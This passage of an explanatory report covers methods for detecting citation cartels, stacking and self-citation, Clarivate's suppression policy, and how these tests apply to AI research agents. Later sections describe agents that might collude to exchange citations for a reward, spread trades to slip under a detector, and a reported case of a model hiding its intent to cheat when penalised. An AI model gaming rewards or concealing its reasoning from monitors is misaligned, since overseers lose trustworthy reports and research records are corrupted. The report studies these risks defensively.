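The highest share was 81 per cent, but that author had only 27 citations, 22 of them from the groups. Another author received far more citations from the groups, 224 out of 436 (51 per cent). The true share may be higher, because the team found more suspicious papers for that author that it had not yet collected. A well-known researcher whom the sellers cited as camouflage would normally have a low share, because most of the researcher's citations would come from elsewhere.

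To find out how unusual identical lists are, the team ran the same search on almost 35,000 high-energy physics papers. They found 309 groups, more than on ResearchGate, but the rate was lower, at about 9 groups per 1,000 papers compared with 80 on ResearchGate. Most of the physics groups involved few citing or few cited papers.

The physics data record only citations between papers in the collection, which can make different reference lists look identical. For example, two papers might each have 30 references and share only one. If that one is the only reference either paper makes to a paper in the collection, their recorded lists are identical. This error creates false groups in the physics data, so the real contrast with ResearchGate may be greater than the measured one.

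The ResearchGate data could have a similar problem. The website loads long reference lists in parts, and the team captured only about a quarter of all references. Two papers could therefore appear to have identical reference lists when only the captured parts match. Comparing the full lists for a sample of the papers would show how often this happened. The missing references could also have hidden other groups.

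Sellers could also defeat the test by changing one reference in each paper. An auditor can allow for this by measuring overlap instead of requiring an exact match:

overlap = references in both lists ÷ different references in the two lists combined.

Two reference lists of 20 that share 19 references contain 21 different references between them, so their overlap is 19 ÷ 21 = 90 per cent. A lower threshold would catch more altered lists but also flag honest researchers who write several papers from one project. The same calculation would work on agents' papers.

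### Reading the text around a citation

Network tests don't use what the citing paper says about the cited one. That information could be useful, since Mohasel Arjomandi found that citing and cited papers had less similar titles behind flagged links than behind comparable unflagged ones.

*Deep Graph Learning for Anomalous Citation Detection* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes a model called GLAD, trained to classify single citations as normal or anomalous. GLAD uses the passage containing a citation to predict whether the citation has a clear purpose, such as criticising the earlier work or using its method. It combines this prediction with the papers' abstracts, their positions in the network, and signs of a personal connection, such as past collaboration between the authors. It could therefore detect one pointless reference to a colleague in an otherwise ordinary paper, which CIDRE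 can't do.

The evidence that GLAD works is thin. No large collection of confirmed anomalous citations existed, so the team simulated one from the citations around eight papers. Five came from the *Cell Transplantation* affair and related cases, and three from groups that CIDRE had flagged. The team labelled 300 of the resulting network's 4,718 citations as anomalous. Some of those labels are doubtful, because one of the eight papers describes crystallography software that many of the citing authors had presumably used. With so few papers, GLAD may also have learned to recognise these particular cases instead of manipulation in general.

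In the test, GLAD flagged 85 per cent of the citations labelled anomalous, and 97 per cent of the citations it flagged had that label. Its accuracy was 91 per cent. These figures are consistent only if about half the citations in the test were anomalous, but only 6 per cent were in the full network. At the same error rates, GLAD would correctly flag about 256 citations in the full network and wrongly flag about 124, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

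A newer system uses the purpose of citations to rank whole communities of papers. In *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs*, Gupta, Udandarao and Bandi (2026) studied 500,000 computer science papers. They used a language model to label about 206,000 citations by purpose, then trained a smaller model on those labels to classify many more. Their ranking combines six measures, including how far citations within a community exceed the expected number and how many are superficial.

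The top-ranked community had 1,079 papers and 254 times as many internal citations as expected. The expected number did not account for fields, so an honest speciality could also score very high. Gupta and colleagues classed 64 per cent of the community's citations as superficial, not much more than the 58 per cent among all the citations they classified. They tested the ranking against simpler versions of itself, not against known cartels, so nobody knows how often it is right.

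### Removing citations and predicting them again

Perturbation methods need neither text nor labelled examples. They remove a random share of the citations from a network, train a model on the rest, and check whether it can predict the missing ones. They repeat this many times and treat the citations that the model rarely recovers as suspicious. *Citation Steadiness Analysis with GraphSAGE Approach* assumes that genuine relationships are easier to predict after random removal than manipulated ones.

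This premise is plausible for a purchased reference that connects two unrelated papers, since nothing else in the network would suggest a link. But an honest citation from one field to another would look just as out of place. Erdoğan and colleagues report that earlier tests found many citations to be unstable. This probably reflects how varied honest citing is more than how common manipulation is.

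The method is least suited to finding cartels. If ten authors all cite one another, removing one of their citations leaves dozens of others connecting the same people. A model could easily predict the missing citation, so the cartel's citations would look like some of the most reliable in the network.

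## Deciding what a flag means and what to do about it

When CIDRE or a simpler test flags a journal, the unusual citations may have an innocent cause. Kojaku and colleagues therefore warn against letting CIDRE make decisions automatically. Somebody has to read the citing papers to find the cause, then decide whether the journal's score should stand.

### Innocent and unclear cases

In the 2017 data, CIDRE flagged four crystallography journals. Two of them had cited a single paper in *Acta Crystallographica Section C* 594 times, which made up 94 per cent of their citations to that journal. The paper describes SHELXL, a program commonly used in crystallography, and both citing journals required authors who used the program to cite the paper. Without these citations, the impact factor of *Section C* would have been 22 per cent lower.

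Someone who has used a program has a good reason to cite it, even if nobody counts citations. But the surgery journals' rule about citing guidelines produced much the same citation pattern. To tell such cases apart, an investigator would have to find out who wrote the rule and whether that person gained from it.

A group of 17 anthropology journals in the 2018 data is harder to judge. Two review articles, one in *American Anthropologist* and one in *Social Anthropology*, made 233 citations to journals in the group, all but three of them to papers from the previous two years. Removing the two reviews would lower four journals' impact factors by more than 26 per cent. But a review of recent research will cite recent papers, so the dates are weak evidence of manipulation. The next year, another review in *Social Anthropology* cited 95 recent papers in a similar group of journals, and its author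 thanked the editors of two of those journals for granting access. The access may just have been to paywalled articles, but it would be worth asking.

An innocent cause can distort a score as badly as a dishonest one. In 2016, one article in the *Keats-Shelley Journal*, "Annual Bibliography for 2015", cited seven literature journals 119 times. References filled 40 of its 42 pages, as expected in a bibliography, but removing its citations would cut the seven journals' impact factors by at least 57 per cent.

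High self-citation can be innocent. *Self-Citation Patterns of Journals Indexed in the Journal Citation Reports* (2021) examined 1,104 journals with self-citation rates above 25 per cent and found that such rates were typical of journals in local languages. Authors who write in a language with few journals probably have few other journals to cite.

### What to check first

Kojaku and colleagues sorted the 159 groups that had not led to a suppression by whether one paper or author supplied or received more than a fifth of the citations within the group. If none did, they checked whether any of the journals shared an editor. The last column of the table below suggests where an investigator might start in each case.

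| Pattern | Groups | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One paper or author supplies many of the citations | 93 | Whether it is a review or bibliography, and whether its author edits a recipient journal |
| One paper or author receives many of the citations | 19 | Whether a rule requires the citation, and whether the cited author handled the citing papers |
| Journals share an editor | 26 | Who accepted the citing papers, and what they asked authors to add |
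| None of these | 21 | What changed in the year when the citations rose |

Each group appears only once, under the first pattern it matched, so groups in the first two rows may also share editors.

It helps to look for a single author. In one group of five engineering journals, one author had written 23 of the 63 papers behind the group's citations, and those 23 papers cited the author's own recent work 313 times. A test of author self-citation would have found these citations immediately, but a test of journal self-citation would have missed most of them because they passed between different journals.

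In another case, papers in one journal cited a second journal 160 times in 2019, and 74 of those citations were to a single author's work. They came from 34 papers, 29 of which appeared in a special issue guest-edited by that author. An expert may be a natural choice for guest editor and also someone contributors would cite anyway. The reviews and decision letters for those 29 papers would show whether the guest editor had asked for the citations.

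In 2019, 52 of the 150 papers in one mathematical journal cited recent papers in a second journal with the same chief editor. Those 52 papers had 126 authors, and 107 of them had never cited the second journal before, so someone may have asked them to. But a little-known journal will always have many first-time citers, so an investigator should compare the share of first-time citers with that of similar journals and ask some of the authors why they cited it.

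Reading a few papers may not help show what a flag means when the citations are spread across many papers and authors. *Laser Physics* cited *Laser Physics Letters* 987 times in 2010 and 1,984 times in 2011, but no paper or author supplied or received more than 8 per cent of the citations. A change in the journal's instructions to authors or a new editor might explain the increase.

Manual checks like these take time. Kojaku and colleagues suggest raising CIDRE's threshold above 0.15 and starting with the groups that remain, since their members depend most heavily on one another.

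### How many flags would be right

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if few journals manipulate their citations. The 2026 edition of the Journal Citation Reports covers 22,643 journals, according to Clarivate's *Advancing transparency and responsible journal evaluation* (2026). Suppose, using invented rates, that 0.5 per cent of these journals manipulate citations, and that a test catches 80 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

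| | Journals | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate citations | 113 | 90 |
| Do not | 22,530 | 225 |
| Total | 22,643 | 315 |

Only 90 of the 315 flags (29 per cent) are right. Someone who punished every flagged journal would punish 225 innocent journals and 90 guilty ones.

A stricter limit makes a larger share of flags correct but misses more manipulators. If it caught 30 per cent of manipulators and wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of other journals, it would flag 34 manipulators and 11 innocent journals. About three quarters of the flags would be correct, but the limit would miss 79 manipulators. This trade-off may be one reason why suppression has tended to catch only extreme cases.

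A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the investigator checks the 315 flagged journals with another test that has the same error rates. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it will flag 72 of the 90 manipulators again but only about 2 of the 225 innocent journals, so 97 per cent of the remaining flags will be right. But a journal in a tiny speciality might fail both tests for the same innocent reason. If half of the 225 did, only 39 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. Reading the papers is a better second check because it uses evidence that citation counts leave out.

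Nobody knows what share of journals manipulate citations, so nobody can calculate what share of flags are false alarms. The revised rule that Mohasel Arjomandi tested flagged 3.4 per cent of journals with enough citations. If 0.5 per cent of those journals were manipulating citations, at least 85 per cent of the flags would be wrong.

### Judging the distortion and not the motive

Clarivate avoids having to prove misconduct by asking only whether citations have distorted a journal's score. In a statement accompanying the 2016 impact factors, it said it made no judgement about editors' intentions. In *The positive case for suppression*, Quaderi, editor-in-chief of the Web of Science, argues that a distortion gives a false picture of the citation network whatever caused it, and that suppression is not meant as a punishment.

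A clear advantage of the policy is that a distortion is much easier to prove than an agreement. The policy would also treat the Keats-Shelley bibliography sensibly, because a journal's score is a poor guide to its influence if removing one article cuts that score by more than half.

A journal can lose its impact factor because of what other journals did. Clarivate's *Our suppression principles* describes how *Bone Research* lost its metrics for 2018 after others stacked citations to it. Clarivate had found no anomaly in the journal's own content, citations or authorship. Suppression may not be meant as a punishment, but authors who need to publish in a journal with an impact factor will probably go elsewhere.

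Editors of other suppressed journals have made similar complaints. The editor of the *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics*, which received 46 per cent of its citations from *Optik*, told Retraction Watch (2024) that his journal had no control over *Optik*'s editors. Robert Mendelsohn, who edits *Climate Change Economics*, said Clarivate found it suspicious that an economics journal received so many citations from an environmental science journal. He thought such links were essential to climate change research and refused to change his policies.

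Large donors object for the opposite reason. Elsevier said that only 0.6 per cent of the citations given by its journal *Resources Policy* went to the two small journals in its case. Clarivate suppressed *Resources Policy* anyway, because those citations gave the small journals a substantial boost. CIDRE tends to miss this kind of donor, so Clarivate was right to consider the effect on the recipients, although the 0.6 per cent suggests that few of the donor's papers were involved.

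Both sides should state what total a percentage refers to. In 2025, Clarivate suppressed *Chemical Methodologies* and *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* for stacking. The head of *Chemical Methodologies*' publisher told Retraction Watch (2025) that 17 per cent of the citations from *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* went to his journal, and attributed this to overlapping subjects. But in Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025), the 17 per cent is the share of *Chemical Methodologies*' impact factor citations that came from *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*. The list also shows that 87 per cent of *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*'s citations to *Chemical Methodologies* fell within the two-year impact factor window. Overlapping subjects could explain the citations, but not their concentration in that window unless most of the relevant papers were recent.

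Wiley, which publishes *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*, said its own investigation had found no integrity issues. In a comment under the article, Alexander Magazinov wrote that he had alerted the journal a year earlier to six papers that together cited one person at least 809 times. If that count is right, an investigator would learn more from those six papers than from the journals' totals.

### Appeals and warnings

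Clarivate notifies publishers before it releases the list, and they can appeal if they supply data. Two appeals succeeded in 2020. Quaderi explained that, in exceptional circumstances, a journal may have "compelling editorial reasons" for citing itself unusually often. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that the reason for a distortion does not matter. Clarivate seems to ignore motives when it flags a journal but to consider the purpose of the citations if the publisher appeals.

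Such explanations don't always succeed. The Embassy of Good Science's *Major indexing service rejects appeals by two suppressed journals* reports that one journal denied any intention to inflate its impact factor and said its niche had few other journals to cite. The denial was irrelevant under Clarivate's policy. The niche argument could have mattered, and the journal could have supported it by showing that other journals in the niche also cited themselves heavily.

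Clarivate can also publish an expression of concern, which warns readers about a journal's citations without removing its impact factor. In 2020 it issued one for the *Journal of Cleaner Production*, where more than 11,000 of about 47,000 references were self-citations. According to Retraction Watch's *Major indexing service sounds alarm on self citations by nearly 50 journals* (2020), the self-citation rate was at least 25 per cent in every journal that Clarivate suppressed that year, and just below 25 per cent in this one. A warning suits a borderline case better than suppression, because a journal should not lose its impact factor over a few more self-citations.

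### Secret limits and open data

Clarivate says it keeps its exact limits secret to prevent gaming. This is reasonable, because an editor who knew the limit could add self-citations until the journal was just below it. But secrecy only partly protects against this, since Clarivate publishes figures for the journals it suppresses. In the 2025 list, the lowest share of self-citations in an impact factor was 49 per cent, almost the same as the 50 per cent Phil Davis found for 2013 to 2015.

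Davis argued in The Scholarly Kitchen (2017) that the limits were far too high and that Clarivate should publish them. Ludo Waltman, a bibliometrician at Leiden University, told him that any rule for suppressing journals would be arbitrary, and that companies that produce metrics know too little about each scientific community to write one. Waltman would instead publish scores for all journals, including suspicious ones, along with statistics that help readers spot gaming.

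One reader replied that the Journal Citation Reports had included self-citation data since the 1970s, and later showed each impact factor without self-citations, but that few people looked. "Transparency allowed discovery – but it didn't prevent the behavior," the reader wrote. A publisher had first noticed citation stacking while using those data to investigate a suspicious rise in an impact factor.

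High limits may also encourage honest editors to copy their rivals. Another reader described editorial board meetings where editors were frustrated by other journals' higher self-citation rates. In a comment on Davis's *Does Journal Suppression Reduce Self-Citation?* (2017), a manager of several journals wrote that they were looking for ethical ways to increase self-citation because their competitors had two to three times as much.

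Outsiders could check Clarivate's decisions more easily if it released the citations behind each suppression. This would reveal little more about the limits than the percentages it already publishes. Subscribers to the Journal Citation Reports can already see which papers contribute to a score, but they need Clarivate's permission to use the data in published bibliometric research.

### Suppressions by year

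In 2018 Clarivate suppressed 20 journals, as The Scholarly Kitchen (2018) reported. Retraction Watch's counts for 2020 to 2025, and the 2026 figure from a training presentation by Delgado (2026), *Sesión D5*, are as follows:

| Release | Journals suppressed |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 33 |
| 2021 | 10 |
| 2022 | 3 |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 17 |
| 2025 | 20 |
| 2026 | 8 |

These numbers partly reflect changes at Clarivate. It introduced new criteria for self-citation in 2020, and all 33 suppressions that year were for self-citation. In 2024 it added about 7,200 journals to the impact factor rankings. Suppressions fell from about 0.3 per cent of the journals covered in 2020 to 0.08 per cent in 2024 and 0.04 per cent in 2026.

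The reasons also vary from year to year. Retraction Watch's *Truly devastating* (2023) reports that three of the four suppressions in 2023 were for stacking. Pesquisa FAPESP counted 11 for stacking and six for self-citation in 2024, and four for stacking and 16 for self-citation in 2025. The falling share could mean that fewer journals manipulate their citations, or that more stay below the limits.

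### What happens after a suppression

Suppression lasts one year, and the journal stays in the Web of Science unless a separate review removes it. Davis (2011), in *Gaming the Impact Factor Puts Journal In Time-out*, wrote that most offenders returned to normal citation behaviour. Kojaku and colleagues found a similar pattern using CIDRE, which detected seven of the suppressed groups in at least two of the years before their suppression, but detected none of the suppressed groups more than a year after it.

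This suggests that suppression works, but some of the groups would probably have disappeared anyway. For example, the two reviews that cited *Cell Transplantation* hundreds of times could raise only one year's impact factor. Other groups may have continued with fewer citations and escaped detection.

A fairer test would compare these groups with similar ones that Clarivate never suppressed. CIDRE flagged one such group, two engineering journals with overlapping editorial boards, every year from 2013 to 2017. In 2017, the donor's citations accounted for 46 per cent of the recipient's impact factor. If most unsuppressed groups lasted that long, the disappearance of the suppressed ones would be much stronger evidence.

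Clarivate can also put a journal on hold, as it did in September 2024 with the very large journal *Heliyon* over concerns about quality. The journal then audited itself and found problems including citation manipulation and compromised peer review. Clarivate lifted the hold in May 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*. Unlike a year without an impact factor, this process led the journal to correct its published record.

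### Citations involving retracted papers

Clarivate began excluding citations to and from retracted papers with the 2025 release, but it still counts the retracted papers in the impact factor's denominator. Suppose a journal has 100 papers and 300 citations, for an impact factor of 3.0. If it retracts 10 papers that received 60 of those citations, its impact factor falls to 240 ÷ 100 = 2.4. If Clarivate also removed those papers from the denominator, the impact factor would be 240 ÷ 90 = 2.7.

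The rule has had little effect so far. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2025* reports that about 20,000 of the 4.6 million citations in the 2024 impact factors, or 0.4 per cent, involved retracted papers, and that the rule affected 1 per cent of journals. Clarivate introduced the rule because retractions were becoming more common and it wanted to act before they caused larger distortions, as Research Information's *Evolving to protect the integrity of the scholarly record* also reports.

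The rule is a weak defence against citation mills because retractions usually come too late. A paper's references count towards impact factors only for the year in which the paper appears, and Clarivate excludes them only if the retraction is available by 31 December of that year. If a mill publishes a paper in March 2025, the journal has about nine months to detect and retract it. Clarivate says that retractions typically take years, so most purchased citations will have raised a journal's impact factor before the citing paper is retracted.

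The rule works better for citations to a retracted paper, because citations to a paper can count towards the impact factor in each of the two years after it appears. If a journal retracts a 2023 paper in 2025, citations to it still count towards the 2024 impact factor but not the 2025 one. This also gives an editor a small reason to delay retracting a well-cited paper until January, when the retraction would come too late to affect the previous year's score.

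## Applying the tests to an automated research pipeline

Bibliometricians designed their tests for people and journals. The tests assume that authors have lasting identities and choose their references independently, that most authors are honest, that there are plenty of citations to count, and that nobody can practise against them thousands of times. Any of these assumptions can fail for research agents. But a pipeline's operator can record and repeat things that Clarivate can't, which makes up for some of the failures.

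### Agents without lasting identities

Because an operator can copy an agent's memory into a new account, a self-citation can look like a citation between strangers.

The operator can prevent this confusion by recording who ran the agent, which model it used and which memory it started with. Suppose an agent's papers have received 40 citations. The agent made 4 of them, copies with the same starting memory made 12, and the operator's other agents made 20. The self-citation share is 10 per cent if only the agent's own citations count, 40 per cent if the copies count as the same author, and 90 per cent if all the operator's agents do. Counting the copies is the best way to catch an agent that has spread over several accounts. Counting by operator matters more in an archive where several operators compete. An outsider without these records could calculate only the 10 per cent.

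### Agents that cite alike without a scheme

Studies of model-written reference lists suggest how alike agents might cite without any agreement.

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, gave GPT-4 the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers without their reference lists and asked it to suggest a work for each citation. About two thirds of the suggested works existed, and these had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the papers' original references. GPT-4's suggestions were also older, which gave them more time to collect citations, but the gap remained when the team compared works from the same period.

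A larger study found the same bias in other fields. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to suggest references for 10,000 papers. More than 60 per cent of the suggestions that existed were among the most cited 1 per cent of works in their field and year, over twice the rate for human references. Almost 29 per cent were suggested for more than one paper.

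In both studies, the models had to answer from memory, and famous papers are probably easier to remember. An agent with a search tool doesn't have this limitation, but its tool may have a similar bias. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system in which a script finds up to 25 papers per query, ranks them by citation count and collects 8 to 15 references in total. The writing agent can cite only those. This prevents invented references, but it also gives every agent that uses the script the same bias toward highly cited work.

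In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of search and most of the influence of reputation from models' citation choices. They collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. They gave eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic random panels of 30 papers, with real titles and abstracts but invented authors, reassigned years and no citation counts. For each panel, the model wrote a short review or position piece that could cite at most ten of the papers.

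The null model for this experiment picks the same number of papers from the same panel at random. The 12 most cited papers receive 15.6 per cent of all citations under the null model, compared with 23.3 to 30.2 per cent under the real models. The models also tended to favour the same papers. The average correlation between two models' preferences was 0.65, and models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same company.

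Eight human experts completed 53 of the same panels and showed no detectable shared preference. One expert completed 41 of the 53, which weakens this as evidence about people in general. If that expert chose almost at random, the papers may have been about equally suitable, or the expert may not have thought the task was worth much effort.

Using several companies' models would not make agents independent. An equal mixture of all eleven models left 72 per cent of the excess overlap between reference lists. The best mixture left about 55 per cent, little better than the roughly 60 per cent left by using only the model with the weakest preferences.

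This matters for the overlap test that can expose citation sellers. Two agents that each choose 10 papers at random from the same 30 will share 3.3 on average, or 20 per cent of the distinct papers across the two lists. The strongest models shared about twice as many as chance predicted. At that rate, two lists would have 6.7 papers in common, an overlap of 50 per cent, even if the agents had not colluded. An auditor should therefore measure how much lists overlap in ordinary runs before setting a limit.

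Shared taste is a less convincing explanation when agents cite one another heavily. Alemohammad and colleagues also ran 12 rounds in which the models could cite model-written papers as well as human ones. The models cited the model-written papers at about the rate expected by chance, and the correlation between different models' preferences was only 0.20 for these papers, compared with 0.68 for the human papers. But each model's own preferences were stable, so several agents running on the same model could favour the same agent-written papers.

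A pipeline can also generate citations by design. *Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system of 30 specialist agents that writes papers from research files. By default, every paper includes a sentence citing the system and its number-checking tool, and the software restores the sentence if it disappears. The sentence serves a legitimate purpose, disclosing the use of AI, but 300 such papers would give the two works 600 citations in total. An auditor should subtract these built-in references before looking for anything else.

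People who write with language models do not seem to inherit the bias towards famous work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) linked preprints from three servers to citation databases. It found that authors who had adopted the models cited a broader range of literature, and it found no sign that the works they cited had more impact. These authors could search for themselves and reject a model's suggestions, but a pipeline lacks that correction if nobody reviews its references.

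### Human baselines that do not fit

An auditor can't use self-citation rates from human papers as the baseline for agents. When GPT-4o suggested references for other people's papers, it chose fewer works by a paper's own authors than those authors had cited. If agents naturally cite themselves less than people do, an agent could greatly increase its self-citation and still look normal by human standards. But GPT-4o's rate is no better as a baseline for an agent, because GPT-4o wasn't citing for papers of its own that it could promote.

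Tests for personal connections have a similar problem. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid the citation sentences in 1,746 language-processing papers and asked six models to fill the gaps with real works. The models chose works that were cited 1.3 to 4.5 times as often as the originals and whose authors were further from the citing authors in the network of past collaborations. Between 11 and 17 per cent of the models' citations disputed or contrasted with the cited work, compared with 19 per cent of the human citations.

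A detector such as GLAD that was trained on human papers might miss citation exchanges between agents, because agents have no co-authors in the usual sense. It might also mistake agents' less critical style for superficial citing. A shared memory, model or operator would be better evidence than co-authorship that two agents are connected.

Another difficulty is that null models estimate normal behaviour from the rest of the network. This works if most authors are honest, but agents trained on the same reward may all learn the same trick. If every agent in an archive doubles its citations to the archive, the expected number of citations for each group doubles too, and no group stands out. The auditor needs a baseline from agents that were never trained on that reward.

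### An invented example with thirty agents

Suppose 30 agents share an archive and write ten papers each. Their 300 papers contain 9,000 references, 900 of them to papers in the archive. Five agents wrote 50 of the papers, with 1,500 references. If agents spread their archive citations evenly, the number within this group should be

900 × (1,500 ÷ 9,000) × (50 ÷ 300) = 25.

The five agents actually cite one another 240 times. The calculation of the expected number allows agents to cite their own papers. If the operator forbids this, the expected number falls to about 21 and the excess is slightly larger.

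The auditor must also account for how many groups were searched to find a suspicious one. Thirty agents form 142,506 possible groups of five. Under a Poisson model, a group with 25 expected citations has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of reaching 45, but nearly 30 of the 142,506 groups would reach it by chance. A total of 240 is far too high to explain by chance, even with that many groups.

A small archive makes some tests less sensitive. Suppose the five agents give 300 of the archive's 900 citations and receive 300. If CIDRE treated the archive as one field, its expected count of citations within the group would be 300 × 300 ÷ 900 = 100, four times the earlier figure, because the suspicious citations have raised the baseline. Among thousands of journals, one group has much less effect on its own expected count.

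Limits designed for journals may not suit the archive either. An average agent receives only 30 archive citations, so a rule that requires 50 excessive ones would miss most individual cases. The operator can collect more data by running the agents longer or repeating the run, which is much easier than waiting for a journal's next volume.

Before rerunning anything, the auditor can check whether agents outside the group also cite its papers often. The other 25 agents give 600 archive citations. If these were spread evenly, the group would receive 100, but it receives only 60, because 240 of its 300 citations come from its own members. The group's high citation count is therefore not due to general popularity. The five agents may cite each other because they work on the same narrow topic, because they share a model that the others don't use, or because they are exchanging citations.

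### Rerunning the pipeline without the reward

To test whether the citation reward caused the excess, an auditor can rerun the pipeline without that reward. Clarivate can't do this with journals. The table gives some possible results for the invented group, each averaged over several runs.

| Citations with the reward | Citations without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 235 | Shared habits, a shared topic or the pipeline's design |
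| 240 | 28 | The reward |
| 240 | 130 | Both |
| 40 | 35 | Mostly an accident of the first run |

In the third case, the excess over 25 falls from 215 to 105, so the reward accounts for about half of it. The fourth case shows why the auditor should also repeat the run with the reward on. The group attracted attention because its count was unusually high, and unusually high counts often fall when a run is repeated.

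Every rerun should start with empty memories, because agents that remember the reward, as Cahyono's colluding agents did, may keep acting on it after it is switched off. A model that was trained to trade citations to earn a reward may also continue without one. In that case, the auditor needs a copy of the model from before that training. Otherwise, an excess that the reward caused would look like a habit unrelated to the reward.

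Full reruns can take a lot of time and computation. Nguyen and Bagci's system took 130 minutes and 2.6 million output tokens (pieces of text) to produce one four-page paper, so 300 such papers would need about 780 million tokens. But the system saves every accepted stage and can restart from any of them. An auditor with records like these could keep the experiments and repeat only the search for references and the writing. This would take less of both and stop differences between the experiments from affecting the comparison.

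The operator could also randomise the reward. Suppose a coin toss decides, for each of the 300 papers, whether citations to it will earn a reward, and the agents know the results. If 150 papers are selected and the reward has no effect, they should receive about 450 of the 900 archive citations. If they receive 600, the reward is almost certainly responsible, because a coin toss can't systematically favour better papers. The operator would still need a run without the reward to learn whether agents added citations or moved them from the unselected papers.

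The studies of Italian promotion rules had no such control, so they could not isolate the effect of the rules as cleanly.

When Luo and colleagues tested whether research agents preferred easy datasets, they replaced the datasets' names with random codes and shuffled their order in every run. An auditor could also replace author names in the archive with random codes and shuffle the search results. If the five agents stop citing one another when they can't see who wrote each paper, they were probably choosing papers by who wrote them.

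Names can influence citations even without an exchange. In Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment, the invented author names and reassigned years explained about 5 per cent of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, and most of that came from the surnames. The auditor should therefore try several sets of random names rather than one.

### What the logs and the cited papers can show

An auditor can build a better null model from the logs, because they record which papers each agent saw. Schmidgall and Moor's archive returns the papers most similar to a query, so agents working on the same topic would keep finding one another's work.

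Suppose the five agents' searches in the invented example returned 3,000 results, 400 of them papers by the group, and the agents cited half of the results. Citing at random from these would produce about 200 citations within the group. The actual 240 would then look much less suspicious, because the search engine explains most of the excess. The auditor should still read the queries, since an agent could write them to bring up a partner's papers.

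Logs can also show an explicit agreement or an instruction to favour certain papers. They have helped an AI auditor find other faults in automated research.

Checking that references exist is easiest before an agent cites them. Xu and colleagues had to do it after publication. Their software flagged 2,530 citations, and 16 people spent about a month reviewing them by hand and found that fewer than a third were invalid. A pipeline that takes every reference directly from a database avoids most of this work.

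The next check is whether the cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. In Nguyen and Bagci's system, an agent compares each citing sentence with the cited paper's abstract. When they made five citations point to the wrong papers, the agent found all five in each of three attempts and wrongly flagged none of six sound citations. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small.

In a larger test, *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 1,453 citations, each with a passage from the cited work. Every model scored above 89 per cent at separating correct citations from incorrect ones, on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. When the models also had to name the type of error, the best score was about 60 per cent. Annotators had created most of the errors deliberately, so natural mistakes might be harder to find.

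The models were best at recognising citations with no support at all, which is useful against crude padding. The team describes a paper on moth pheromones that thousands of unrelated studies appeared to cite because reference links resolved incorrectly. One citing sentence was about electronic devices. These false citations would make the paper look like a sudden success by citation count, but a support check would immediately find the mismatch.

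Support checks don't catch a reference that is accurate but unnecessary. An agent could write that many researchers have studied a problem and cite ten papers by its partners, all of which did study it. The auditor could remove each reference in turn and check whether any claim loses its support. Honest papers also contain unnecessary references, so the useful comparison is with papers the same agents wrote in runs without the reward.

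### Trials on machine-written reference lists

There are no known trials of cartel or stacking tests on agent-written papers. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment to test whether a classifier could tell GPT-4o's reference lists from human ones. For each list, they mapped the citations among the listed works and measured features such as how tightly the works clustered.

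A classifier using these network features could tell GPT-4o's lists from human ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using the same features, a classifier could tell human lists from random papers in the same field 90 per cent of the time. Accuracy on GPT-4o's lists rose to 83 per cent with a classifier that used the meaning of the titles and abstracts instead of the network, and to 93 per cent with a neural network that used both kinds of information.

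The weak result for network features is not very surprising. Humans wrote the citations among the listed works, so even a list generated by GPT-4o had a mostly human citation network. Mobini and colleagues also examined each list separately, but shared habits and citation exchanges appear only when an auditor compares many lists. They were trying to identify whether a human or a machine wrote a list, and a machine-written list is not necessarily manipulated.

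An operator could run the missing trial in a pipeline by instructing five agents in a test archive to exchange citations, then seeing whether an auditor who doesn't know which five can find them. Repeating this with 30, 60 and 120 exchanged citations would show how large an exchange must be before each test detects it. Running the same tests on archives with no exchange would give the false alarm rate. Researchers who study journals rarely know for certain which ones are innocent, so they can't measure detection or false alarm rates as directly.

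Agents told to trade may behave differently from agents that discover trading on their own. A test that misses the planted groups is probably unreliable, but one that finds them could still miss subtler exchanges.

### When the detector becomes a penalty

An operator who subtracts points whenever a good detector flags an agent discourages the behaviour that the detector recognises, but also rewards any form of manipulation that it misses.

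Suppose the penalty applies when one agent cites another more than five times. In the group of five, each agent receives 12 citations from each of its four partners, 48 in total, so the penalty would apply. If the group grows to 13, each agent can still receive 48 citations with only four from each of its 12 partners. The penalty would then no longer apply, although more agents are trading citations.

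No experiment mentioned here has shown agents doing this with citations, but models have done similar things under other penalties. When Mule and colleagues penalised a model for short answers, it repeated a few sentences to reach the required length. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model penalised for reasoning openly about cheating could learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating. Nguyen and Bagci also cite research in which repeated self-criticism raised a critic's scores without improving the text.

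Keeping the limit secret, as Clarivate does, would not help for long. An agent in training may get thousands of scores in a day, and the attempts that lost points would soon reveal the limit.

Removing the credit is safer than punishing a statistical sign of manipulation. If the score ignores all citations between agents with the same operator, those agents gain nothing by trading citations with each other, however they arrange the trades. This works only if each agent's operator can be identified reliably, and it does not prevent trades between agents with different operators.

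The operator should also keep at least one detector out of training and use it only for audits. Using it to choose among finished agents would gradually make it less reliable too. An operator who trains 20 versions and keeps the one with the fewest flags may select the version that is best at avoiding them.

### Which tests to use

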